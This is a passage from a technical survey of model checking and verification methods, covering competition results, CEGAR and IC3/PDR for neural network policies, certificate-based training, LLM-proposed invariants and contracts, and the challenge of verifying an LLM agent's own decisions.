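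The mixture of problems also affects the totals. Almost half of the reachability tasks at SV-COMP, 6,789 of 14,375, belong to one family called "Hardness", and all of these programs are correct. Judging by its score, CPAchecker solved about 4,300 of them. It solved 56% of all reachability tasks, but about 49% of those outside this family. The hardware organisers limit this effect by capping the number of problems from each family, though the cap's effect depends on how families are defined.

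Developers can study most of the problems in advance. The SV-COMP tasks are public, and teams repeatedly run their tools on them and fix what goes wrong before the final evaluation. This improves the tools, but the results may overstate how well the tools would do on unfamiliar code. At HWMCC, some people submit both problems and tools. In 2025, for instance, a group from Hong Kong contributed 611 problems and helped develop two of the competing tools.

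SV-COMP medals do not always go to the strongest available tool, because the competition still runs older tools that nobody actively maintains but excludes them from the rankings. Two of these, VeriAbs and VeriAbsL, scored 14,056 and 14,404 in reachability, ahead of CPAchecker's winning 12,866.

The gap between 83% in hardware and 56% in software doesn't measure how much easier hardware is, because the processor time and the tasks both differ. A hardware tool can use 16 cores for an hour, 64 times the processor time a software tool gets. SV-COMP does include 1,224 C programs derived from hardware designs, but even on those the best tool, Nacpa, earned only 450 of 1,951 possible points.

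## What happened when these methods were tried on small learned policies?

When a learned policy controls a system, each step depends on a neural network's output as well as on the kind of gates or program statements found in the hardware and software competitions. Researchers have proved some of these systems safe for runs of any length, but the networks were small and most of the proofs needed solvers made for neural networks. The general-purpose model checker in the main comparison proved no policy safe, and its IC3 engine never finished.

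### One copy of the network per query

The most direct transfer of CEGAR to learned policies is policy predicate abstraction, which Vinzent and colleagues introduced in 2022. It works like ordinary predicate abstraction but keeps only the steps that the policy takes. To decide whether an action leads from one group to another, a solver looks for a state s such that

- s belongs to the first group,
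- the action is permitted in s and leads to the second group,
- the network, given s as input, rates this action highest.

This query contains one copy of the network, but bounded model checking needs a copy for every step of the run. A network with two hidden layers of 64 ReLUs each has up to 2¹²⁸ patterns of active and inactive ReLUs, and ten copies have up to 2¹²⁸⁰.

Even one copy of the network was too much for a general-purpose SMT solver. Vinzent and colleagues found their method impractical until they added faster tests that can rule out a step early. One test ignores the network and checks whether the step is possible. Another checks whether the network picks the action anywhere in the group, and if it doesn't, the tool can skip every step from that group that uses the action.

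A further test lets whole-number variables take fractional values so that it can use Marabou, a solver specialised in ReLU networks. If there is no solution with fractions allowed, there is none in whole numbers either. If Marabou returns a solution with n = 3.5, the tool can try again with n ≤ 3 and then with n ≥ 4.

### Steps that the network would not take

The 2022 tool needed a person to choose the predicates. In 2023, Vinzent and colleagues added CEGAR to find them automatically. Unlike in ordinary CEGAR, a path through the abstraction can be spurious even if the real system permits every step on it, because the network would have selected a different action.

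Suppose the mail agent has no gate, so it may send at any time, and that it can start at any inbox position from 0 to 499. A network chooses its actions as follows:

- If it has not read the secret, it reads it.
- If it has read the secret but has no approval, it asks for approval when n is below 700 and sends mail when n is 700 or more.
- If it has both, it browses.

This policy never leaks the secret. It reads the secret at a position below 500, gets approval immediately and then browses forever. It would leak if it held the secret without approval at position 700 or later, but no run reaches that state.

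With the predicates l, t and a, the abstraction contains the path "read, send, leak" because the group with t=1, a=0 and l=0 includes positions from 700 upwards, where the network sends. To check this path, the tool first ignores the network and uses a solver to find a concrete run that follows the path. One such run starts at n=0, reads the secret and sends it. The tool then runs the network on each state in that run, which takes almost no time. After the read at n=0, the network asks for approval instead of sending, so this run does not show that the policy leaks.

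Vinzent and colleagues tried two ways to refine the abstraction. One, witness splitting, compares the state in the run with a witness, which is a state in the same group where the network does choose the action. If the witness has n=700, the two states differ only in n, and the tool adds the predicate n < 700. After this split, a read leaves the agent in a group where the network always asks for approval, so the proof succeeds. A witness at n=850 would have left positions 700 to 849 in that group, and the tool would have had to split it again.

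Concretization exclusion instead separates the state in the run, here n=0, from every other state. The next run might start at n=1 and the one after at n=2, so the tool could need 500 refinements, one for each starting position.

Checking only one run per refinement can miss a leak at first, because the policy may not follow that run but still leak along the same path from a different starting state. Ruling this out immediately would require a formula containing a copy of the network for each step. Vinzent and colleagues avoid this formula and prove that their method, like ordinary CEGAR on a finite system, still gives the right answer eventually.

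### The 2023 experiment

Vinzent and colleagues tested the method on three kinds of AI planning task. In Blocksworld, the policy rearranges blocks and must never have more than a fixed number of them on the table. In the 8-puzzle, it slides tiles and must avoid certain tile positions. In Transport, a truck delivers packages and has to cross a bridge with limited capacity.

Moving a block or tile can fail, which increases the cost of moving it. Some policies took these costs into account and others ignored them. The verifier treated every failure as possible at any time, so a proof of safety holds no matter how often moves fail.

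Each network had two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 ReLUs. The tool had 12 hours and 4 GB of memory per policy. These are the results with witness splitting:

| Task | Move costs | 2×16 | 2×32 | 2×64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 blocks | ignored | safe, 9 s | safe, 13 s | safe, 82 s |
| 4 blocks | considered | safe, 6 min | safe, 10 min | safe, 7.0 h |
| 6 blocks | ignored | safe, 4 min | safe, 5 min | safe, 1.6 h |
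| 6 blocks | considered | safe, 40 min | safe, 22 min | no answer |
| 8 blocks | ignored | safe, 8.1 h | no answer | no answer |
| 8 blocks | considered | unsafe, 3 min | no answer | no answer |
| 8-puzzle | ignored | unsafe, 5 min | safe, 11.1 h | safe, 11.7 h |
| 8-puzzle | considered | unsafe, 2.2 h | no answer | no answer |
| Transport | none | unsafe, 1 s | unsafe, 64 s | unsafe, 1 s |

Of the 27 policies, the tool proved 14 safe, found 6 unsafe and gave no answer on 7. The size of the task mattered as much as the size of the network. With costs ignored and 16 ReLUs per layer, going from four blocks to eight raised the time from 9 seconds to 8.1 hours. The largest proof, for the 8-puzzle, took 66 rounds of CEGAR and 128 predicates.

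Concretization exclusion was faster on 11 policies, mostly easy ones, but solved 17 in total, compared with 20 for witness splitting. Search order made a bigger difference. The tool first explores the groups that match the forbidden states on the most predicates, and without this rule witness splitting solved only 13.

All six counterexamples were between one and four actions long, so the experiment says little about policies that fail only after a long run.

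A policy that gets stuck can also receive a "safe" verdict. In these experiments, the run stopped if the network chose an action that was not permitted. Many practical systems instead take the permitted action that the network scores highest. Vinzent and Hoffmann (2024), in *Neural Action Policy Safety Verification*, extended the method to such policies and made it almost as fast as before.

### Why did the general-purpose tool fail?

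Vinzent and colleagues also translated each network into constraints for nuXmv, a general-purpose model checker. One of its engines, a variant of bounded model checking, found all six unsafe policies. On three of them, nuXmv's fastest engine was 10 to 22 times faster than the specialised tool, but on the three Transport policies it was at least 11 times slower.

None of nuXmv's engines proved any policy safe, although all except plain bounded model checking can prove safety in principle. The IC3 engine and one of the predicate abstraction engines did not finish on any of the 27 policies, even the unsafe ones.

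IC3 probably failed because each query was too slow. nuXmv has no built-in support for neural networks, so every ReLU became an ordinary either-or condition for a general solver. The 2022 work on policy predicate abstraction had already found exact queries of this kind too slow. IC3 may also need a great many of them, since every attempt to drop a condition from a lemma is another query. The number of network copies does not explain the failure, because each IC3 query covers only one step. Vinzent and colleagues don't report how long individual queries took, so slow queries may not be the only problem.

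The experiment tested one encoding and one implementation of IC3, so it doesn't show that IC3 cannot work on neural policies. An adapted version could use Marabou, but its queries would not fit that solver easily. Marabou accepts a list of linear conditions on a network's inputs and outputs that must all hold. Policy predicate abstraction describes each group of states with such a list, but a clause in an IC3 frame can contain several alternatives, so a tool might have to split one query into many.

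The July 2026 survey by Marzari and colleagues includes no IC3/PDR-based method in its main table of verification methods for learned policies. The table also omits policy predicate abstraction, so it is not exhaustive.

The group in Saarbrücken later built on CEGAR. Witness splitting can add a predicate for every variable that differs between two states, even if most of them did not affect the network's choice. In *Policy-Specific Abstraction Predicate Selection in Neural Policy Safety Verification*, Vinzent, Wu and colleagues used a solver to find variables that could change without affecting the choice, and split only on the others. This sometimes helped, but no version was consistently best. *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction* applied the method to policies made of decision trees by replacing Marabou with Veritas, a tool for analysing such trees.

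### From yes or no to probabilities

Under a worst-case analysis, a truck's policy is unsafe even if the truck drops a package only once in a million trips. In *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann (2026) instead computed bounds on the probability that a policy reaches a forbidden state from the worst starting state, over runs of any length. Where the model allows several outcomes without giving their probabilities, the calculation assumes the worst one.

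In this setting, a counterexample usually needs more than one path, and the tool may have to combine many unlikely paths to show that the risk exceeds 15%. The combined counterexample can be false even if the policy can follow every path in it. Suppose two paths each have a probability of 10% but begin in different starting states, which the abstraction has grouped together. The abstraction adds the two probabilities and reports a risk of 20%, although no real starting state has a risk above 10%. The tool then adds predicates that separate the starting states.

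Vinzent and colleagues tested this method on 32 policies for modified versions of the earlier tasks. For instance, blocks could fall onto the table at random, which made failures more likely. The tool again had 12 hours per policy and finished on 16:

- For six policies, it found a narrow range. The lowest was 17% to 19%, for four blocks and a network with two layers of 64 ReLUs, and the highest was 37% to 41%.
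- For the other ten, it showed that the risk was at least 95%.

Ten of the 16 unfinished cases ended with a range of 10% to 100%, which is too wide to tell us much. The lowest upper limit for any policy was 19%, so the experiment did not show that any policy was safe enough for a serious application, but it did show that the method can measure the risk of some policies quite precisely.

The main difficulty was often the number of paths. In eight cases the tool had to collect more than 10,000 paths, and it failed to finish six of those cases. Vinzent and colleagues also tried five general-purpose probabilistic model checkers. Only Storm solved any case, and it solved just one, in 180 seconds, compared with less than 80 for the specialised tool.

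### Controllers for computer networks

*Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Amir, Schapira and Katz, 2021) uses k-induction instead of CEGAR. Its tool, whiRL 2.0, looks for k consecutive states that violate a property, starting from any state, even one the system can't reach. If there is no such sequence, and no shorter violation from an initial state, the property holds for runs of any length. The formula it checks contains a copy of the policy network for each of the k states, so the method is practical only if a small k is enough.

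The main example was Aurora, a policy that sets how fast a computer sends data over the internet. Its input is three measurements from each of its last ten decisions, such as how much delays have grown. The network has one hidden layer of 48 ReLUs.

Amir and colleagues proved that Aurora eventually increases its sending rate if conditions stay excellent and eventually reduces it if conditions stay poor. The first proof needed k=2 and took a few seconds, while the second needed k=5 and took about 4.5 hours. The tool reduced the search by using the fact that consecutive inputs share nine of their ten sets of measurements.

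Amir and colleagues call these liveness properties, but the proofs establish something stronger. In the first case, Aurora never goes two consecutive states under excellent conditions without increasing its rate. This is a safety property because it sets a deadline.

They also studied Pensieve, which chooses the resolution of streamed video. They proved that it lowers the resolution before a download ends if conditions are poor. The proof took about 20 minutes and assumed that each four-second piece of video takes between 4 and 15 seconds to download.

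The third system, DeepRM, assigns computing jobs to machines. An earlier version of whiRL had found individual cases in which DeepRM tried to schedule a job when no resources were free. whiRL 2.0 proved within seconds that the fault is general, by ignoring the inputs that describe free resources. Whenever the queue is full of identical jobs, DeepRM ranks scheduling the second job above waiting, whatever resources are available.

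#### Searching for limits on a decision

whiRL 2.0 can also help to find invariants. A person chooses the kind of condition, and the tool finds the exact limit by binary search. One search looked for the largest cut that Aurora might make to its sending rate under excellent conditions, when it should make none. The tool guesses a limit, asks Marabou whether Aurora can exceed it, and raises or lowers the guess accordingly. The search took seconds because each query covers only one decision. For the same reason, the result does not by itself describe what happens over a long run.

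Amir and colleagues then trained several copies of Aurora to about the same average reward and ran a similar search. Some copies responded to the ratio between the highest and lowest of certain past measurements, and others to the absolute size of those measurements. A property proved for one copy may therefore not hold for another that performs equally well in training.

### Splitting the induction check

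An inductive invariant avoids the need for several copies of the network, because its main check covers a single step. For a system with a neural controller, the check is

F(s) ∧ Network(s, a) ∧ World(s, a, s′) implies F(s′)

where F is the proposed invariant, a is the action that the network chooses in state s, and World describes what that action does. This formula is difficult for existing tools. General SMT solvers struggle with the network, and specialised network verifiers often can't express how the world responds.

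Zhou and Tripakis (2023), in *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, split the check in two by adding a "bridge" condition B:

1. F(s) ∧ Network(s, a) implies B(s, a)
2. B(s, a) ∧ World(s, a, s′) implies F(s′)

A network verifier handles the first part and an SMT solver the second. Together they imply the original formula.

Their test system was an object moving through a two-dimensional maze. Its position is (x, y), the network outputs (a, b), and the next position is (x + 0.1a, y + 0.1b). The proposed invariant was the rectangle

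0.25 ≤ x ≤ 0.95 and 0.55 ≤ y ≤ 0.95

which lies inside the permitted area and contains all starting positions.

The tool builds B automatically. It first computes limits on the network's outputs for the whole rectangle. If a can be as high as 1 somewhere in it, these limits alone would allow a step from x=0.95 to x=1.05, which is outside. The tool therefore cuts the rectangle into four and computes new limits for each piece. An output of a=1 is safe in a piece where x is at most 0.85. If a piece touches the right-hand edge, the tool has to show that a is never positive there, and it keeps cutting until the limits are tight enough.

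Zhou and Tripakis compared this with giving the undivided formula to Z3, a general SMT solver, with a one-hour limit. In the noisy version of the maze, the object moves 50% to 100% of the intended distance.

| Hidden layers | Undivided | Undivided, noisy | Split | Split, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2×32 | 52 s | 40 s | 0.7 s | 0.8 s |
| 2×48 | 410 s | 3,002 s | 0.5 s | 0.4 s |
| 2×56 | 1,204 s | over 1 h | 0.4 s | 0.5 s |
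| 2×64 | over 1 h | over 1 h | 0.8 s | 0.6 s |
| 2×128 | over 1 h | over 1 h | 2.2 s | 1.4 s |
| 2×1024 | over 1 h | over 1 h | 1.9 s | 5.2 s |

The undivided check timed out on networks of size 2×64 and larger in the ordinary maze, and 2×56 and larger in the noisy one. The split check always finished. It confirmed the invariant for every network except the 2×128 one in the ordinary maze, where it found positions from which the object leaves the rectangle. As with any failed induction check, this does not prove that the controller is unsafe.

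Cutting a region in half along every dimension gives four pieces in the maze, which has only two state variables, but would give about a billion with Aurora's 30 inputs. A better rule might cut only along the dimensions that matter.

Zhou and Tripakis also supplied the invariant by hand. IC3/PDR finds invariants automatically for hardware, and Zhou and Tripakis aim to automate the search for neural controllers in future work. Another approach is to train a policy together with its proof.

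Verification can also start with an invariant from a mathematical proof about the physical system. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) uses such an invariant to limit the states in which the network has to be checked. The safety result covers any number of rounds of interaction between the controller and the system.

### Safety for a limited time

Many tools for neural controllers start with the set of initial states and compute a set that contains every possible state after one step, then after two, and so on, instead of looking for an invariant. If none of the first 50 sets includes a forbidden state, the system is safe for 50 steps, but not necessarily for longer.

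The sets usually contain some states that the system cannot reach. Because each new set builds on the previous one, this excess can grow until a set includes a forbidden state and the tool can no longer prove anything. Marzari and colleagues call this growing imprecision a main weakness of the approach. Dividing the states into smaller regions can reduce it but takes more time.

Zhou and Tripakis tried two such tools, NNV and JuliaReach, on their maze. NNV analysed 50 steps with the 2×1024 network in a few seconds. In some other cases, both tools failed because their sets had become too large. An inductive proof checks only one step, so this kind of error can't build up, but the proof needs a suitable invariant.

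The search can also run backwards from the forbidden states. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2022) first finds a region containing every state that could enter the forbidden set in one step under any allowed control. It then computes limits on the network's outputs inside that region and uses those limits to shrink the region. Repeating this gives a region for each earlier step. If no initial state lies in any of these regions, the system cannot enter the forbidden set within the number of steps checked.

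IC3/PDR also works backwards, but its lemmas can together form a proof for runs of any length, while these regions cover only a fixed number of steps.

*Verified Probabilistic Policies* (2022) takes a similar approach to policies that choose their actions at random. It uses abstraction to calculate an upper limit on the probability that such a policy fails within a fixed number of steps. The 2026 method of Vinzent and colleagues covers any number of steps, but it requires the network to choose the same action every time it is in a given state.

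### The largest policies

The largest policy in these experiments with a published network size is Zhou and Tripakis's controller, which has two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLUs each and about a million parameters. The proof took seconds, but it concerned an object with two coordinates, and a person had supplied the invariant.

Policy predicate abstraction finds its own predicates and handles tasks with more variables. The largest networks it was tried on in 2023 had 128 hidden ReLUs, and those in the 2026 probabilistic experiments were no bigger. Network size alone is a poor guide to difficulty here too. The 2023 tool proved a 2×64 policy for six blocks safe in 1.6 hours, but after 12 hours it had not determined whether a 2×32 policy for eight blocks was safe.

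An LLM with a billion parameters is about a thousand times larger than the 2×1024 maze controller, and its input can be thousands of words instead of two numbers.

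## Can a learned model supply the proof that search does not find?

The proof for the largest of those policies relied on an invariant that a person had written. A learned model could write the invariant instead, even if it is often wrong, because checking an invariant doesn't depend on where it came from. The model proposes an invariant, and a solver runs the usual three checks on it. If one fails, the solver returns a state that shows why, and the model proposes another invariant.

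*CIll* (Su, Bu and colleagues, 2026) uses such a guess-and-check loop for hardware. A bad guess wastes time, but it can't lead to a false verdict of "safe" as long as the model can change only the proof. A model that could also edit the property or the transition system might make the proof easy by weakening the claim.

Guesses can fail in several ways, as these examples for the mail agent show:

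- "The gate is never open once the agent has read the secret" is false, because approval after a read opens it. Bounded model checking finds this run in two steps.
- "n never exceeds 999" is true and inductive, but useless. It does not exclude the state from which a send leaks the secret.
- "l=0" is true but not inductive, so the proof needs another fact.

A model that reads the system's source code might guess better than IC3/PDR, because the exponential lower bound of Feldman and colleagues doesn't apply to such a model. The worst case is still hard, but people who write real systems usually have a reason to think their designs will work, and the code may reveal that reason.

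### Neural networks as invariants

Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues, in *Let a Neural Network Be Your Invariant*, train a small network to serve as the invariant itself. The network V gives each state a number, and the invariant consists of all states whose number is at most some threshold κ. For the mail agent, a single ReLU would be enough:

V = l + max(0, t − a − f), with κ = 0

The second term is 1 if t=1, a=0 and f=0, and 0 otherwise. V ≤ 0 therefore holds in the same 7,000 states as the handmade invariant F.

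The same network can prove liveness by acting as a progress measure. For example, if a counter c must reach 60, the value 60 − c falls with every tick and can't keep falling forever. In general, V must never rise inside the invariant, and it must fall by at least 1 whenever the system passes through a state that an endless violation would visit infinitely often. Since V has only finitely many values, no such violation can occur.

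Training starts with no data. An optimiser looks for whole-number weights that satisfy the conditions on every example collected so far, and an SMT solver searches all possible states for a step that violates those conditions. Each such step becomes a new example. If no weights fit the examples, the tool adds neurons to the network one at a time. This loop entirely replaces IC3/PDR's method of collecting lemmas, and the final check still covers only one step of the system.

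Giacobbe and colleagues compared their tool with three conventional model checkers on 634 tasks, with five hours per task:

| Kind of property | Tasks | Neural | ABC | nuXmv | rIC3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 206 | 190 | 206 | 206 | 196 |
| Liveness | 219 | 192 | 78 | 180 | 110 |
| Both combined | 209 | 172 | 96 | 154 | 129 |

For forbidden outcomes, which are safety properties, the network gave no advantage. ABC and nuXmv solved every task, while the neural tool failed on 16, all from the same design. The test was also too easy to show much, since both the neural tool and the fastest competing tool finished within a second on 80% of the safety tasks. The neural tool did better on liveness, where it was faster than every competing tool on 66% of tasks. All the tasks came from 11 textbook hardware designs, and the method does not yet handle arrays.

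### Certificates for learned controllers

For a system that moves through physical space, the corresponding proof is a barrier certificate, a function that is low in the starting states, high in the unsafe ones, and never crosses from low to high during a run. Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers*, combine one with a progress measure. Their function V must satisfy these conditions, with α greater than β:

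1. V ≤ β in every starting state.
2. V ≥ α in every unsafe state.
3. From any state outside the goal with V ≤ β, the next step lowers V by at least ε.
4. V never falls below some limit γ.

V starts at or below β and only falls during a run, so the run can't reach an unsafe state. The run must also reach the goal, because V can fall for at most (β − γ)/ε steps.

Mandal and colleagues train two neural networks together, one as the controller and one as the certificate. The training penalises violations of the certificate's conditions at sampled states. Marabou, the solver for ReLU networks, then searches all states for further violations, which are added to the training data with extra weight. A failed check can therefore change the controller as well as the certificate, whereas CEGAR and IC3/PDR can only look for a proof about the system they are given.

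Their test case was a spacecraft that has to dock with another while obeying a speed limit that gets stricter as it approaches. The certificate method produced a controller that provably did both. Methods that compute sets of reachable states failed on the same problem. One divided the states into cells and tried to show that every path through the cells leads to the goal, but it kept finding loops, even with smaller cells.

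Mandal and colleagues also tried k-induction, the method used by whiRL 2.0. On the original controller, with two layers of 256 neurons, they found counterexamples in many regions for every k they tried. They then made the problem easier by cutting each layer to 20 neurons, changing the reward to favour direct approaches, and starting the spacecraft within 5 metres of its target instead of 150. For the new controller, Marabou proved in all 71 regions of the state space that either the distance or the speed drops within 12 steps. Half of these proofs took less than two seconds, but the slowest took 72 minutes. The proofs don't show that the spacecraft docks, which would require a second property that Mandal and colleagues left for later.

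### Policies trained to be verifiable

Mandal and colleagues call this approach design for verification. Another example is the tool Trainify, which uses CEGAR in the training loop. It divides the state space into boxes and trains a policy whose only input is which box the system is in.

One of Trainify's tasks is to drive an underpowered car up a hill. The state consists of the car's position and velocity, and a box might cover positions from 0 to 0.2 and velocities from 0 to 0.02. The network receives these four limits as input, so it picks the same action everywhere in the box. To find out where the car can go from the box, Trainify runs the network once and then analyses only the physics. An ordinary model checker can search the resulting graph of boxes. If it finds a violation, Trainify splits the boxes responsible, for example into positions from 0 to 0.1 and from 0.1 to 0.2, and trains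 the policy again.

Unlike ordinary CEGAR, Trainify doesn't check whether a counterexample is spurious before it splits a box, so it may split some boxes unnecessarily. In exchange, the size of the network hardly affects verification time. On six standard control tasks, Trainify proved every property its developers had chosen. In ten comparisons with conventional training, its policies earned more reward in four, the same in four and less in two. But these tasks have only a few state variables, and the number of boxes can grow exponentially as variables are added.

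*Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett, 2025) trains a policy that receives the exact state as input. At every round of training, a fast but imprecise verifier computes a box around all the states the system could reach at each time step. Training then penalises boxes that overlap obstacles, lie far from the goal or are large.

They trained two policies for a simple vehicle, one with a strong penalty on size and one with a weak one. The vehicle behaved almost identically under both, but the strong penalty led to much smaller boxes. In another run, the box for step 23 lay entirely inside the box for step 22, which proves that the vehicle never leaves the larger box once inside. The method also worked for a model of a quadrotor drone with six state variables and a network with layers of 24, 48 and 24 neurons, but only for 20 steps.

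The penalties encourage safety but don't guarantee it, so the finished policy still needs a separate check. The two approaches suggest that a small task often has many policies that perform about equally well, and that training can pick one that is easier to verify. In these experiments, doing so reduced reward only slightly. The spacecraft involved a different tradeoff, because its controller was verifiable partly because the task was much smaller.

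### Lemmas written by language models

A language model can read a circuit's source code and suggest lemmas in the same terms. Su and colleagues give an example in which a circuit adds three numbers in two different orders. It first computes

r₁ = a + b, r₂ = c, r₃ = a + c, r₄ = b

and in the next cycle d₁ = r₁ + r₂ and d₂ = r₃ + r₄. The property is that d₁ and d₂ are always equal. One extra fact, r₁ + r₂ = r₃ + r₄, completes the proof. Standard IC3 has to express this fact in clauses about single bits, and the number of clauses grows exponentially with the number of bits in each register.

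CIll gives an LLM the source code and a counterexample to induction, and the LLM proposes facts that would exclude the counterexample. Bounded model checking filters out many false proposals. IC3 then tries to prove the rest within a fixed time, so the LLM doesn't have to work out every detail. With this method, Su and colleagues proved that two small processors, NERV and PicoRV32, comply with the RISC-V instruction set, which they say no model checker had managed before. The proofs replace multiplication and division with simpler operations that the test framework provides.

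*Agentic-IC3* (Fan, Cho and colleagues, 2026) keeps IC3 as the main algorithm and uses an LLM for generalisation, the step that turns one dangerous state into a lemma about many. In the paper's example, two copies of a controller must finish at the same time. To exclude a state in which only the first copy is done, a conventional tool learns the lemma that one bit of that copy's state is 0. This is true after one step but not later, like lemma B in the mail agent's proof. The LLM instead proposes that both copies are in the same state, which is always true.

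The tool shows the LLM several states at once to discourage lemmas that fit only one example. It solved 10 of 14 hardware problems within an hour each, including four that three conventional tools all failed to solve. Fourteen problems is a small sample, so the result is weak evidence of how often the method would help on other designs.

An LLM can also improve a model checker without taking part in any proof. *IC3-Evolve* uses an LLM to rewrite small parts of an IC3 program, and accepts a change only if the program's proofs and counterexamples still pass independent checks. The finished program runs without the LLM.

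### Contracts for larger programs

For software, Pirzada, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CONVER*, use an LLM to choose the abstraction in a CEGAR loop. Their tool, ConVer, splits a C program into functions and has the LLM write a contract for each. A contract states what must be true before the function runs, what will be true afterwards, and which variables the function may change. ESBMC, a bounded model checker, then makes two checks:

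- With every function call replaced by its contract, does the whole program satisfy the property?
- Does each function satisfy its own contract?

If the mail agent were a C program, the contract for its read function could specify that the gate is closed afterwards. If the contract specified only that the agent now has the secret, the first check would find a spurious leak, and the LLM would have to strengthen the contract. If the contract also specified that n is 0 afterwards, the second check would fail because reading doesn't change n, and the LLM would have to weaken the contract.

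Pirzada and colleagues tested ConVer with three LLMs:

| Programs | Number | Verified, depending on the LLM |
|---|---|---|
| Simple exercises, mostly under 100 lines | 45 | 37 to 43 |
| Short programs rewritten in C by an LLM | 17 | 14 or 15 |
| Functions that read security certificates | 6 | 2 or 3 |
| Programs with difficult loops or recursion | 11 | 6 or 7 |
| Machine-translated programs of 1,998 to 4,328 lines | 24 | 11 to 15 |

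ESBMC alone verified 10 of the 24 longest programs, and the best LLM added five. These programs were translated from a language called Lingua Franca. PolyVer, a related tool, verified all 22 programs in its own test by working on the much shorter originals. The comparison is not exact, but it suggests that a better description of the system can help more than better guesses.

Some of the results also cover only small inputs. For the programs with difficult loops, Pirzada and colleagues used fixed-size arrays and set limits such as eight elements.

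### Repairing a failed proof

Verus, a verifier for Rust programs, needs a person or an LLM to write the loop invariants. When an invariant fails, Verus may report only that it does not hold at the end of the loop. *EXVERUS* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found that extracting a counterexample from Verus's solver is hardly practical. For a short function that finds the largest number in a list, the solver received a 7,083-line formula and returned "unknown" with a 3,130-line log.

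Their tool, ExVerus, has the LLM write a much smaller formula about the failed step, for example by assuming the list has only two elements. A solver then finds a readable counterexample, such as a list of two −1s with 0 recorded as the maximum. For errors in loop invariants, Verus checks whether the counterexample is real by running one loop iteration from that state. The LLM proposes several repairs, and ExVerus continues with the one that excludes the most counterexamples.

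These are the success rates with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the strongest of the five LLMs tested. "Messages only" means the LLM saw only the error messages from Verus.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Messages only | AutoVerus | ExVerus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerusBench | 146 | 83.6% | 75.3% | 88.4% |
| DafnyBench | 67 | 95.5% | 95.5% | 95.5% |
| HumanEval | 68 | 29.4% | 27.9% | 41.2% |
| LeetCode | 28 | 25.0% | 14.3% | 28.6% |

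AutoVerus, an earlier tool, was at a disadvantage because its developers had built it for an older version of Verus. A fairer comparison is with a simpler method that uses only error messages, and ExVerus improves on that method only modestly except on HumanEval. On the LeetCode tasks, which average about 200 lines, ExVerus solved eight and the simpler method solved seven. The choice of LLM mattered more. On HumanEval, ExVerus solved 14.7% of tasks with GPT-4o and 41.2% with Sonnet 4.5, so newer models would probably do better.

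Counterexamples don't help every model. In a more controlled test, *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents* (Liu, Sala and colleagues, 2026) had LLMs work out a hidden text pattern from examples. Counterexamples, together with prompts to reflect on mistakes and repair them, raised success on the hardest patterns from 3.2% to 38.1% in one set and from 38.9% to 74.1% in another. But in the ConVer experiments, the best LLM solved two more of the 45 simple exercises when given detailed feedback from counterexamples, while Claude Haiku 4.5 solved two fewer. Haiku wrote more contracts with syntax errors, and the tool stored these errors as real counterexamples.

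### What better guessing leaves unsolved

LLMs are likely to get better at this, and they can already use the checkers. *FM Meets AI* (Beyer, Lemberger and Wachowitz) gave coding agents access to more than 60 verifiers, along with competition results to help them choose one. If an LLM could find every short invariant, the search that takes most of the time in CEGAR and IC3/PDR would no longer be the bottleneck.

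But no LLM can prove a false property. If the mail agent's gate stays open after a read at n=999, there is no invariant to find, and the LLM could keep guessing forever. ConVer stops after at most ten rounds of refinement and reports no answer, which could mean that the program is unsafe or that the LLM didn't find the right contracts. An LLM might notice the bug by reading the code, and a tool could confirm it by reproducing the leak the LLM describes.

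A proof also can't correct a property that leaves something out. If the description of the mail program omits calendar invitations, a better LLM will only find the misleading proof sooner. Yang and colleagues warn that people may confuse passing the verifier with doing what the author intended. Errors can also enter before verification starts. For the ConVer test, an LLM had rewritten 24 short programs in C, and Pirzada and colleagues had to drop seven because the LLM had introduced mistakes that made verification fail. Verification would not have revealed a mistake that didn't affect the property.

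Finally, checking the invariant must be computationally feasible. Even with a correct invariant for their maze, Zhou and Tripakis had to split the check in two before it became practical for larger networks. If an invariant depends on what an LLM will do, the check would have to include the LLM, however good the guessed invariant is.

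## Can an LLM's own decisions be model checked?

Suppose the mail agent has no gate, an LLM chooses its actions, and the claim is that this LLM never sends the secret without approval. A proof would have to analyse the LLM, which requires an exact description of four things:

- **The inputs.** Someone has to define the set of texts that the LLM may receive. GPT-2, a small LLM from 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens (words or pieces of words), which allows about 4 × 10³⁷ inputs of only eight tokens.
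- **The computation.** Many verifiers treat a network as if it worked with exact real numbers, but computers round after each operation. If two tokens have almost the same score, rounding can decide which one wins.
- **The sampling rule.** An LLM gives every token a probability, and a separate program picks one. The standard formula never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so with unrestricted sampling the LLM can produce any text, including the command that sends the secret. "Never" is then false, and a proof can at best limit the probability. "Never" can be true if the program always picks the likeliest token or discards unlikely ones.
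- **The state.** The LLM's next action depends on the conversation so far, so the state has to include all of it. There are more than 10^4,700 possible conversations of 1,000 GPT-2 tokens.

Encoding a single agent action also takes a large formula, because an LLM runs once for every token it writes. If it writes 200 tokens before it acts, the formula for that action contains 200 copies of the network.

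### What network verifiers can handle

The best public evidence comes from VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural network verifiers. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. α,β-CROWN computes limits on the value of each node. When those limits are too loose, it splits the problem into cases. Vibecheck, which its developers built with Claude Code in two months, came second with 3,108.

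These are some of the networks:

| Network | Parameters | Property |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | The label stays the same when one or more pixels change slightly |
| Two vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | The label stays the same when each colour value changes by at most 1/255 |
| Text classifiers | 4,000 | Every point in a box around a sentence's paraphrases gets the right label |
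| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | The network gives suitable advice throughout a range of situations |
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000 to 4,000 | The certificate's conditions hold in every state of a bounded region |

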